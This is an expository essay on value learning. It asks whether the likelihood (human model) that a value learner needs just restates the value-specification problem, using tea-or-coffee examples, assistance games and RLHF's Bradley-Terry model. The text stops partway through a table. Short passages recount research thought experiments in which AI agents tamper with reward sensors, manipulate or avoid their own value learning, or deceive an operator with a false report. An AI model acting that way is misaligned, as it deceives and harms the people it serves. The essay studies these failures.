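# Does a value learner's likelihood restate the problem of specifying values?

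## Value learners and the likelihood they need

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts without knowing what it should aim at and infers this from evidence, such as what people say, choose or label as good. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about in a formal language, and a capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong description could do great harm. If the agent could learn what people want in much the way it learns other things, nobody would have to write the description.

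An agent can learn from evidence only if it has a rule connecting the evidence to what it is trying to find out. A doctor who sees a rash can infer measles because she has a view of how often measles and other illnesses produce such a rash. A value learner needs a similar rule for human behaviour, one that gives the probability that a person would say or choose something if they held particular values. Statisticians call this rule a likelihood, and somebody has to supply it. People disagree about whether supplying it is any easier than writing down the values themselves, and understanding the disagreement requires the formulas.

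### From rewards to utility functions

Dewey builds up to the value learner from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general learning agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes AIXI as a loop. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. The agent doesn't know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far. It gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted mixture. Nobody can run AIXI as it stands, and Hutter regards it as more a definition than an algorithm.

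A shorthand will do for present purposes. Let h stand for a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and receives from the start to some last cycle m. Let e stand for the part that has already happened and a for an action the agent is considering. P(h | e, a) is the probability the agent gives to h, once e has happened and if it now does a. In cycle k the reward maximizer takes the action

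argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) · [r_k + … + r_m]

where r_k to r_m are the rewards from now to the end, Σ_h adds up over all possible histories, and argmax_a picks the action that makes the total largest. (Hutter's full formula alternates between maximizing and averaging, cycle by cycle, because the agent's own later choices are part of h.)

Dewey objects that such an agent's goal is reward, which isn't what anyone wanted from it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one tampers with its sensor so that it always reports 1.

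One repair is to drop the reward and give the agent a utility function U, which assigns a number to each history directly. The agent then takes

argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) · U(h).

Since a history includes the agent's own actions, U can give a low number to any history in which the agent interferes with its sensors. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the same kind of agent, with utilities between 0 and 1, and treats AIXI as the special case in which the utility comes from a reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that an AIXI-style agent has a best policy for every continuous utility function, roughly one where longer and longer stretches of a history settle its value more and more closely. It also shows that without continuity a best policy may not exist. Suppose the agent gets 1 − 1/t for first taking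 a certain action at step t, and a late reward counts as much as an early one. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best.

Choosing which function to put in is a separate problem. Everitt and Hutter give "make humans happy" as an example of a vague, high-level aim that a designer might have to turn into a formula. They add that if the agent represents the world inside a neural network whose contents the designer can't read, the designer may not even have the terms needed to write the formula.

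The specification problem is to state formally what an agent should aim at, so that maximizing it gives what people want. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it slightly more broadly, as the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, and he separates it from the problem of computing that behaviour. A solution may assume infinite computing power or unlimited questions to a human, so a critic who thinks value learning fails to solve the specification problem can't base the argument on a shortage of data or computing power. Shah treats value learning as a proposed solution to this problem only. Even a perfect definition would leave other questions open, such as what an agent does while its estimate of the utility function is still poor.

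### Dewey's value learner

The value learner keeps the formula for the agent with a utility function but replaces the one function by a pool of candidates. Each candidate U has a probability P(U | h) of being the right one, given the history h. The agent takes

argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h).

For each possible history h, the inner sum multiplies the number that each candidate U assigns to h by that candidate's probability given h, P(U | h), and adds the results over the pool. The outer sum then averages these totals over histories, as before. P(h | e, a) is a forecast of what will happen, while P(U | h) is an assessment of goals.

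*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates how value learning differs from maximizing reward. Suppose an owner occasionally calls something the AI did "friendly". A reward maximizer would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else, and tricking the owner into saying it more often would only make it a worse clue.

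It matters that P(U | h) conditions on the whole of h, including the part that hasn't happened yet. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why with an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a utility function that counts cakes and 1/2 to one that counts deaths, and it can ask which is right. Suppose it judges every outcome by its present mixture of the two. If it asks, it will end up either baking a cake, worth 0.5, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. If it causes the deaths without asking, it gets 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it instead judges each future by the probabilities that will hold in that future, as Dewey's formula requires, asking is worth half of 1 plus half of 3, which is 2, so it asks.

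Once a designer has fixed the pool and the rule P(U | h), the inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h), depends only on h. It therefore assigns a single number to each history, which makes it a utility function. A commenter made essentially this point under Dewey's wiki article *value loading*, which sets out a close relative of the formula. Mathematically, then, a value learner is an agent with one fixed utility function, and whoever writes P(U | h) has indirectly written that function. This isn't necessarily as hard as writing the function directly, since someone can specify a number as "the year in which my grandmother's eldest sister was born" without knowing the number. But the designer still has to write something that determines how good every possible history is.

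Dewey acknowledges this in his abstract, where he promises agents that can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, provided that designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". In the formula, that idea is the rule P(U | h).

### The pool, the prior and the likelihood

Dewey writes P(U | h) in one piece. Bayes' rule takes it apart:

P(U | h) = P(U) · P(h | U) / P(h).

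P(U) is the prior, the probability of the candidate before any evidence. P(h | U) is the likelihood, the probability of the history if U is the right utility function. The left-hand side is the posterior. P(h) is determined by the priors and likelihoods, since it is the sum of P(U′) · P(h | U′) over every candidate U′ in the pool, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* entry calls "likelihood" an unfortunate but now unavoidable term. It does confuse people, because the likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the candidate, not of the candidate given the evidence.

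So a designer has to supply three things. The pool of candidate utility functions comes first, because evidence can't raise the probability of a candidate that isn't in it. One participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group asked why we should expect to produce a pool that includes an adequate utility function at all. That's a fair question, though using a very large pool, such as every function that a computer program can express, partly addresses it.

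The prior is more familiar. Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller had earlier proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable and estimating its distribution from a database of other people's utility functions, which interviewers had partly elicited. It isn't obvious whose uncertainty a prior over utility functions expresses. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take it to be the designer's. They assume that people could write a program that captures their own preferences if they had enough time, and they use "specification uncertainty" for people's uncertainty about which program that would be before they have written it. On their account, the designer already has the preferences but hasn't done the work of writing them out.

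The likelihood is easy to overlook. In comparing agent designs, Everitt and Hutter say the designer must specify the utility function for a utility agent, P(u | observation) for a value learner, and only the prior for their own variant, which learns a utility function from rewards. But the variant also has a likelihood, which Everitt and Hutter build into the definitions. If u is the true utility function, then in state s the reward equals u(s) with probability 1. This is a strong assumption about people, because it requires the person who gives the rewards to always report the exact utility of the situation. Under this rule, one mistaken reward sends the probability of the true utility function to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

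Dewey's formula allows a designer to write the posterior directly, without a likelihood, but Armstrong describes how the agent may then manipulate its own learning. In the example of cakes and deaths, suppose the agent can already predict that the answer to its question will be "cake", but the directly written rule shifts probability only when somebody gives the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking preserves the half-and-half mixture and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If the choice were between three cakes and one death, it would scheme to get the answer. Armstrong's remedy is to require that the expected probability of each candidate after any action equal its probability now. He finds that this must also hold conditional on any further fact, because a source that will say "the right option is the hard one" can leave the overall probabilities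 at one half and still be worth avoiding. A posterior derived from a prior and a likelihood by Bayes' rule meets the requirement, as long as the agent's actions don't alter which utility function is right. An agent that can predict the answer has then already updated on it. This is a good reason to use a likelihood, in addition to making the designer's assumptions easier to see.

Although a history contains weather and traffic as well as human behaviour, a value learner's likelihood can leave most of it out. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concerns a method for inferring a reward function from an expert's actions. The probabilities with which the world passes from one state to the next are the same under every reward function, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. This leaves the probability of the expert's actions given the reward. The method works with any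 model of the expert, "each such model just resulting in a different likelihood function". The designer of a value learner therefore has to write a human model, an account of how a person's statements and choices depend on what the person values. The usual choice in practice is the Boltzmann model, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones but don't always pick the best.

### Tea or coffee

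Suppose an agent has to bring a visitor a drink. It has two candidate utility functions in its pool. One assigns 1 to every history in which the visitor gets tea and 0 to all others, and the other does the same for coffee. Each has a prior probability of 1/2. The visitor then says "tea".

Suppose the designer has written that people who want tea say "tea" with probability 0.9, and that people who want coffee say it with probability 0.1, perhaps because they are distracted. Then the posterior for tea is

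(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the agent brings tea. Now suppose the designer expects guests who politely ask for the opposite of what they want, and has written 0.2 and 0.8 instead. The same word from the same visitor gives tea a posterior of 0.2, and the agent brings coffee. With 0.5 and 0.5 the posterior stays at 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the visitor said "tea" a thousand times.

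Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so 0.09 and 0.01 would give the same result as 0.9 and 0.1. The numbers also determine whether the agent has any reason to ask. If the agent doesn't ask, either drink has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking raises this to 0.9 under the plain-speaking likelihood and to 0.8 under the polite one, but leaves it at 0.5 under one in which words are noise.

The visitor cannot show this agent that its likelihood is wrong by saying more, because the agent interprets each new remark by the rule it already has. Suppose it has the polite rule, but the visitor is plain-spoken and names the drink she wants nine times out of ten. The agent will bring the wrong drink nine times out of ten, while expecting to be right eight times out of ten. She can protest, but the agent can learn from a protest only if the designer has also specified how probable a protest is under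 each candidate.

### Two questions

Supplying the likelihood may be the original specification problem in another place, or it may be an easier problem. To write 0.9 and 0.1 rather than 0.2 and 0.8, the designer had to know how the visitor's words relate to her wants. For human values at large, the designer would have to know all the ways in which people misspeak, give in to temptation, flatter each other and fail to know their own minds. A commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* argued that attempts to write down what we want go wrong, and that pointing at data about humans doesn't avoid this, because somebody must still specify what "the human" is and how to treat a human who is inconsistent, and will get that wrong too. On the other hand, the likelihood may be easier to specify because "people mostly ask for what they want" is much shorter than a list of everything that people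 want.

The other question is what P(U | h) is a probability of. In the drinks example there seems to be a plain fact, since the visitor either wants tea or doesn't. It is much less clear that there is such a fact about everything a person values, let alone everything humanity values. Dewey writes C(u) for the "correctness" of a utility function u, and he lists what C should state about u among the formula's unsolved parts: "that it is true? believed by humans?" Bostrom calls the missing condition the value criterion. Armstrong explicitly declines to assume that there are moral truths for the agent to find. He uses "moral fact" to mean whatever the programmers have made the agent treat as relevant to its morality, which makes it hard to see how an agent that follows its likelihood correctly could ever be wrong about values. Yet the agent that brought coffee to a plain-spoken tea drinker surely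 was wrong. This leaves open what makes one candidate in the pool the true utility function once somebody has chosen the likelihood.

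## Likelihoods that designers have written

Designers of a value learner choose a formula that gives likelihoods for any candidate utility function, rather than writing 0.9 and 0.1 by hand for every remark a visitor might make. Choosing a formula commits them to a claim about how people behave. They need different formulas for different kinds of evidence, because people reveal what they want differently when they choose something, compare two things, write a reward function or rate a possible future.

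### Choices

For choices, the Boltzmann model takes this form:

P(a | s, U) = exp(β · Q_U(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q_U(s, b)).

Here s is the person's situation and a is what she does. Q_U(s, a) is the utility she can expect, according to U, if she does a and then carries on sensibly. The sum runs over everything she could have done, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0. At β = 0 she picks at random, at β = 2.2 she picks tea with probability 0.9, and at β = 5 she picks it with probability above 0.99. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls such a person "noisily expert" and cites work from 2007 and 2008 that inferred rewards from behaviour in this way.

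In this model, how often a person makes a mistake depends only on how much utility the mistake loses, with larger losses being rarer. The strength of a preference therefore shows only in how often the person fails to act on it. Since β and Q_U appear only as a product, halving β and doubling every utility leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. The designer decides between these readings by setting β, and the decision matters once the agent compares preferences across people, such as one person's desire for tea and another's for sleep.

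Assuming that people make no mistakes throws information away. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how much error a robot expected from its human teacher, and the robot did best when it expected an intermediate amount. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that would make the same path the best one.

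The designer also has to decide what counts as one option. Suppose a person likes tea and coffee equally, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the designer lists tea in a blue mug and tea in a white mug separately, the probability of tea rises to 2/3, although the person's preferences haven't changed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) avoids this problem in a block-building task by merging all placements that differ only in position or direction. This works because the paper stipulates that the person doesn't care about position or direction, and that stipulation already specifies a small part of her utility function.

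The model's claim is false in ordinary cases, such as that of an office worker who has ordered lentil soup every day for a year because she ordered it on her first day and it was fine. She might like the curry much better, but she has never tried it. Under the Boltzmann model, two hundred bowls of soup are overwhelming evidence that she prefers soup. Her mistake doesn't depend on how much better she would like the curry, and it persists because she learns nothing about the curry by ordering soup. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies people who are still finding out what they like, and shows that a machine that treats them as noisy experts can leave them worse off than having no machine at all.

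### Comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became widely known through ChatGPT, relies on comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. The likelihood that connects marks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

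P(A preferred to B | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so a lead of 2.2 points again gives a probability of 0.9. Developers normally keep only the scoring function that makes the marks most probable, whereas Dewey's agent would keep a weighted pool, but both use the likelihood in the same way.

The formula encodes the claim that each answer has a single score, and that only the gap between two answers' scores affects which one a person marks. One testable consequence is that if people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, they must prefer A to C nine times out of ten, because the odds multiply.

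Now suppose someone compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and marks whichever wins on two of the three. Answer A is the most accurate, second on clarity and the longest. B is second on accuracy, the least clear and the shortest. C is the least accurate, the clearest and second on brevity. She marks A over B, B over C, and C over A, every time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If she sees each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, as if she were indifferent, even though her choice within each pair never varies.

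Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds less contrived failures. How a screen displays two choices affects which one people pick. Preferences also drift as people work through a long batch of examples, yet the usual models treat each judgment as independent of earlier ones.

### A reward function as evidence

A designer could try to avoid all this by writing a reward function herself. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat even this function as evidence about what she wants, and they point out that the function then needs its own likelihood.

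Their example is Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, and she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in. *Inverse Reward Design* treats what Alice wrote as a proxy for her true utility function, and assumes that a proxy is likely to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. As a formula,

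P(proxy | U, training world) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the average utility, according to U, of what the robot does in the training world when it pursues the proxy. As before, β says how good the person is at the task, which is now designing rewards. The training world contains no lava, so a true utility function that hates lava and one that ignores it make Alice's proxy equally probable. The posterior therefore leaves the value of lava as uncertain as it was in the prior.

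This uncertainty isn't enough to keep the robot out of the lava. If the prior treats lava as no more likely to be bad than good, lava's expected value is zero, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will drive through it as it would a dirt path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add risk-averse planning, which makes the robot avoid places whose value it is unsure about. In their simulations, the combination kept the robot off the lava even without a lava detector.

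Because the likelihood is only proportional to exp(β · V), the agent has to divide by the total over every proxy that Alice could have written to get a probability, and computing V for each proxy means solving a planning problem. The paper compares this with ordinary conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". What the agent can infer from the proxy likewise depends on what else Alice could have written, so the agent's designer must also supply the list of possible proxies.

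The formula assumes that designers write reward functions with only the training world in mind. Suppose Alice knows that the robot may one day encounter ice, so she includes a heavy penalty for ice although there is none in training. The penalty doesn't change what the robot does in training, so V is the same with or without it. With this likelihood, the agent therefore learns nothing from the penalty, even though Alice included it to express exactly what she wanted.

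### Asking modelled people

Instead of inferring values from what people do, an agent could ask them to rate outcomes. Bill Hibbard proposes this on a grand scale. In Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a first system watches people for a period and builds a statistical model of them without acting on the world itself. A second system then puts questions to the modelled people. For a possible future history h, it asks the model of person d for a number between 0 and 1. The model is probabilistic, so the conversation could go in various ways, and the system takes the average answer:

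u_d(h) = Σ_z P(z) · w(z) / Σ_z P(z),

where z is a conversation that ends with an answer and w(z) is the answer. In the simplest version, the agent's utility function is the average of u_d(h) over everybody.

Most of the further details are meant to stop the agent from cheating. If people in the future did the rating, the agent could raise its score by altering them, so Hibbard has the models of present-day people explore a simulation of the future and rate that. If a person has died by the time of the rating, her rating counts as 0, because leaving her out of the average would give the agent a reason to kill people who are hard to please.

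Hibbard's formula implies a likelihood, though he never writes one. Unlike Everitt and Hutter, who treat every reward as exact, Hibbard lets individual answers vary and assumes that their average equals the true utility. He also assumes that different people mean the same thing by the same number, but some people rate almost everything between 0.9 and 1, while others use the whole scale. Hibbard likens setting the same limits on everyone's ratings to "one person, one vote", but a person whose ratings range from 0 to 1 has as much influence on the average as ten whose ratings range from 0.9 to 1. He concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings, but does so because the alternative is an agent that serves one person.

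### Assistance games

The Boltzmann model, as usually applied, describes someone who acts as if no machine were watching. People who know a machine is learning from them behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed in 2016 that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A good teacher would stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

They responded by treating the person and the machine as players in a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which people now usually call an assistance game. The two players share one payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, which is drawn at the start from a prior that both players know. At each step, both players see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. The machine's policy can depend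 on the states and actions so far but not on θ. Because the payoff is the human's, a machine that learns that she wants coffee tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

Each value of θ corresponds to a candidate utility function. When the human does a in state s, the machine updates by

P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(θ | s) · π_H(a | s, θ),

where π_H is the human's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each of her actions for each θ. So the human's policy is the likelihood. In general the policy can also depend on what the machine currently believes, since she may act differently towards a machine that already has the right idea.

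A designer can fix the human's policy in advance and compute the machine's best response, as Fern and colleagues did in an earlier version of the framework, which treats the human as part of the environment. The designer can also solve for both policies together, so that the likelihood comes out of the calculation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the general framework to a setting with about 10^400 possible values of θ, where most earlier experiments had around ten.

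In an example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she wants a balance and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, so she does better by giving up 0.02 on her own turn.

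The human does better by sacrificing whenever 51 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The solution therefore contains a likelihood, in which the human chooses one of each with probability 1 inside that interval and 0 outside it. A human who ignored the robot would choose one of each only at exactly θ = 0.5. The interval follows from the payoffs, so nobody had to write it down. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a 2017 paper on assistance games, traces the word "cooperative" to this incentive to be informative.

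The older method for solving such games took a lot of computation and assumed a perfectly rational human. It had to consider every rule by which the human might turn preferences into actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for any plan the robot might adopt, one can compute directly how good each action is for a human who knows her preferences θ. This reduces the computation by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences. It also allows for a human who makes mistakes, for instance one who follows a Boltzmann rule over values that take the robot's reactions into account. But the calculation needs the probability of each of her actions, so the designer still has to supply the rule that generates her mistakes.

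### Two conventions

The payoffs may not determine how even a perfectly rational human plays. Suppose a visitor wants either tea or coffee, with probability 1/2 each. She can't speak, but she can show a red card or a green card. The machine then brings tea or coffee. Whichever card she shows, both players get 1 if she receives the drink she wants and 0 if she doesn't.

The human has four policies without randomization, since she can assign either card to either preference, and the machine has four as well. That makes sixteen pairs. Twelve of them earn 0.5 on average, because she shows the same card whatever she wants or because the machine ignores the cards. The other four are the pairs in which both players use the cards:

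| | Machine reads red as tea | Machine reads red as coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor shows red for tea | 1 | 0 |
| Visitor shows red for coffee | 0 | 1 |

Two of these are optimal. In one, the probability of a red card is 1 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee. In the other, these probabilities are reversed. If a machine solves the game and picks the first solution, but the visitor uses the second, it will bring the wrong drink every time, whereas choosing by coin toss would be right half the time.

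More computing power would not help. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for one convention supports the other equally well. The rules of the game leave the likelihood open, and someone has to assume how this particular visitor plays. The machine in the earlier drinks example could reasonably expect "tea" to mean tea because centuries of usage have settled what the word means, but that is a fact about English speakers and not part of the payoffs.

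Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2016. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do "if they can coordinate perfectly" before the human learns θ, and they left the case of several optimal pairs to future work. The difficulty is general in game theory. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) explains that players may easily work out which joint actions are best but still not know which of them to adopt. The problem also comes up with physical robots. In *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022), a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad or a marker. The robot interprets her movements by a convention she doesn't know, and it isn't told which object she wants.

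Opposite conventions can also arise from natural habits. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell considers a person who is learning by trial which of several options is best. She proposes an option, the machine decides which one they take, and only she sees whether it went well. If she proposes the same option again after a success and a different one after a failure, the machine can infer from each proposal how the last attempt went. He proves that the machine can then do as well as if it had seen the results itself. A person who switches after successes and stays after failures conveys just as much. But if the machine expects one habit and she has the other, it mistakes every success for a failure, and the pair can end up minimizing her utility.

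In a variant where the person's own choices take effect, the two habits are no longer equally good, because switching away from a success does her some harm. Similarly, if showing red were slightly tiresome for coffee drinkers, red for tea would be the only optimal convention. Red for coffee would still be stable, though, because a coffee drinker who switched to green to save herself the trouble would get tea from a machine that reads red as coffee. So even when one convention is best, the designer has to assume that people have found it.

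### Finding a convention

Two papers from July 2026 look for ways to arrive at a convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from how the person would act if she were alone. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

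A person who ignores the robot and makes no mistakes must put her block at the side if she wants the first shape. If she wants the second, she can start with either position. A block at the side therefore has probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 this is 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the second shape. Starting on top wouldn't have helped her, since that fits only the second shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the first shape, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't change this.

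Lazarski and Fernández Fisac then suppose that she anticipates such a robot and that it responds slightly randomly, so even a small change in its beliefs matters to her. If she wants the second shape, starting on top is now better than starting at the side, because it leaves the robot in no doubt. If she wants the first shape, she still starts at the side. A robot that expects her to reason like this can be practically certain that a block at the side means she wants the first shape. The paper proves that this single round of anticipation gives optimal play for the whole game if the game is "action-separable", which means that each goal ends up with actions of its own and that the person loses nothing by using them.

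The person who acts as if alone is a focal point here, a solution that people settle on because it stands out, like noon when two people have to meet and haven't agreed on a time. The designers still had to write her policy, and they used the Boltzmann model again. The method has nothing to start from in the two-card case, because a visitor on her own has no reason to show either card, so both are equally likely whatever she wants. The robot therefore learns nothing from the card she shows, anticipating the robot's response gives her no reason to prefer one, and the algorithm classifies the game as not action-separable.

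Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot is useful even if its model of the person is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what she does and so gives her more control. This is plausible if she has time to learn how it responds, but the added control is not much help to someone who can show only one card and will receive only one drink.

With more rounds, the players can learn a convention. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play many times without a common language. In each round the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees her action, responds, and then sees the reward. The card game is easy in this setting because, if the visitor sticks to her convention, the assistant can identify it after one wrong drink.

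Larger games are much harder. With N preferences, M human actions and K assistant actions, there are M^N · K^M pairs of policies, which is sixteen for the cards but 10^20 with ten of each. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure how far the players' total reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned. For the fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, they give both players efficient algorithms whose shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve this for a larger fraction, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human tell the assistant which policy to follow, the shortfall grows more slowly, at roughly √T. It is not known whether they can reach that rate without a code.

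The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, one that works out what a central planner would have both players do and then carries out her half of the plan. It also requires the assistant to observe the reward after every round. But a value learner that has brought the wrong drink observes only a frown or a protest, which it also has to interpret through its likelihood.

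## Is writing the likelihood as hard as writing the utility function?

Every likelihood described so far depends on an assumption about how people behave. Designers make these assumptions to avoid having to write down what people value. But if writing a likelihood for human values in general takes as much insight as writing down the values themselves, building a value learner saves the designer no work.

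### The problem one level up

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) compares a value learner to an AI whose owner has sealed her utility function in an envelope and told the AI to maximize whatever is inside. An assistance game replaces the envelope with the owner's brain. Alexander worries that a brain, unlike the envelope, may not contain a utility function at all. An AI that looked for whatever triggers the brain's reward circuits might conclude that people want heroin. An AI that inferred values from behaviour might see that Alexander spent the day writing and rewriting his essay, and conclude that he enjoys deleting paragraphs.

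Somebody has to choose the rule for finding a person's preferences, and some of the possible rules would be disastrous. Value learning was attractive because nobody would have to hard-code the preferences themselves and get them right the first time. Alexander writes that "we've kicked the can up a meta-level", since somebody now has to hard-code the rule correctly on the first try.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, presents this difficulty as an engineering task. He considers a system that has built a detailed model of the world, including its operator. Its designers mark off the part of the model that represents the operator, and then must write explicit rules for extracting her preferences from it. Soares grants that the model may already contain the information the system needs, but the trouble is getting the system to use it in the right way.

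He gives the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use what it saved to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. The operator may well be happier in the second case if she believes the report. A rule that infers her preferences from how she responds to what she observes would therefore favour the betrayal, though she would be horrified if she knew about it.

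The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and he thinks it is still wide open.

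Suppose the table shows that a woman sets her alarm for six every evening and presses the snooze button until seven every morning. She may want to get up at six but be too weak-willed to do it, or she may want to sleep until seven and be fooling herself when she sets the alarm. An agent could imitate her without knowing which is true, but to help her do better it has to decide whether the alarm or the snoozing is the mistake, and no entry in the table is labelled a mistake. Any further entry, including what she would say if asked, is more behaviour that may be mistaken.

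This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". It determines which parts of a person's behaviour the agent should keep and which it should throw out. Accuracy, the usual standard in machine learning, doesn't help in choosing an error model, because a perfectly accurate model of the woman would reproduce her snoozing. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely.

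Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, adds that nobody had yet proposed even pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program, that would take in observations of people and output a goal they could realistically intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also worked. He considers a button that people press if something goes wrong, but some plans go wrong in ways that people don't notice until it is too late, and others destroy the button or alter the people. He also warns about rules that work on a small scale and then fail, such as the rule that something good has happened if the humans smiled.

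These writers give good reasons to think that writing a likelihood for human values is very hard, but it is less clear that they show it to be as hard as writing the values themselves. Christiano compares it with writing a complete model of behaviour, which isn't a utility function, and Yudkowsky's evidence is that nobody had succeeded by 2017. They both claim that the designer still has to choose a likelihood however much data there is, and that claim can be made exact.

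### From any remark to any conclusion

Take a pool of finitely many candidates and a prior P that gives each of them a probability above zero. Let d be one piece of evidence, which may be a single word or a year of recordings. Let Q be any other way of distributing probability over the same candidates. Now define a likelihood for d by

L(U) = c · Q(U) / P(U),

where c is a positive number no greater than the smallest value of P(U)/Q(U) among the candidates to which Q gives any probability. An agent that uses this likelihood will have exactly Q as its posterior once it has observed d.

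Because c is small enough, L(U) always lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives P(U) · L(U) = c · Q(U). The probabilities in Q add up to 1, so the sum of c · Q(U) over the pool is c. Bayes' rule divides c · Q(U) by this sum, so the posterior is Q(U).

Suppose the drinks agent can also bring cocoa. Its prior P is 0.5 for tea and 0.25 each for coffee and cocoa. The visitor says "tea", and a perverse designer wants the agent to conclude that she probably wants cocoa. The designer's target Q is 0.1 for tea, 0.2 for coffee and 0.7 for cocoa. The ratios P/Q are 5, 1.25 and about 0.36, so c = 0.25 is small enough.

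| She wants | Prior | Likelihood of "tea" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Coffee | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
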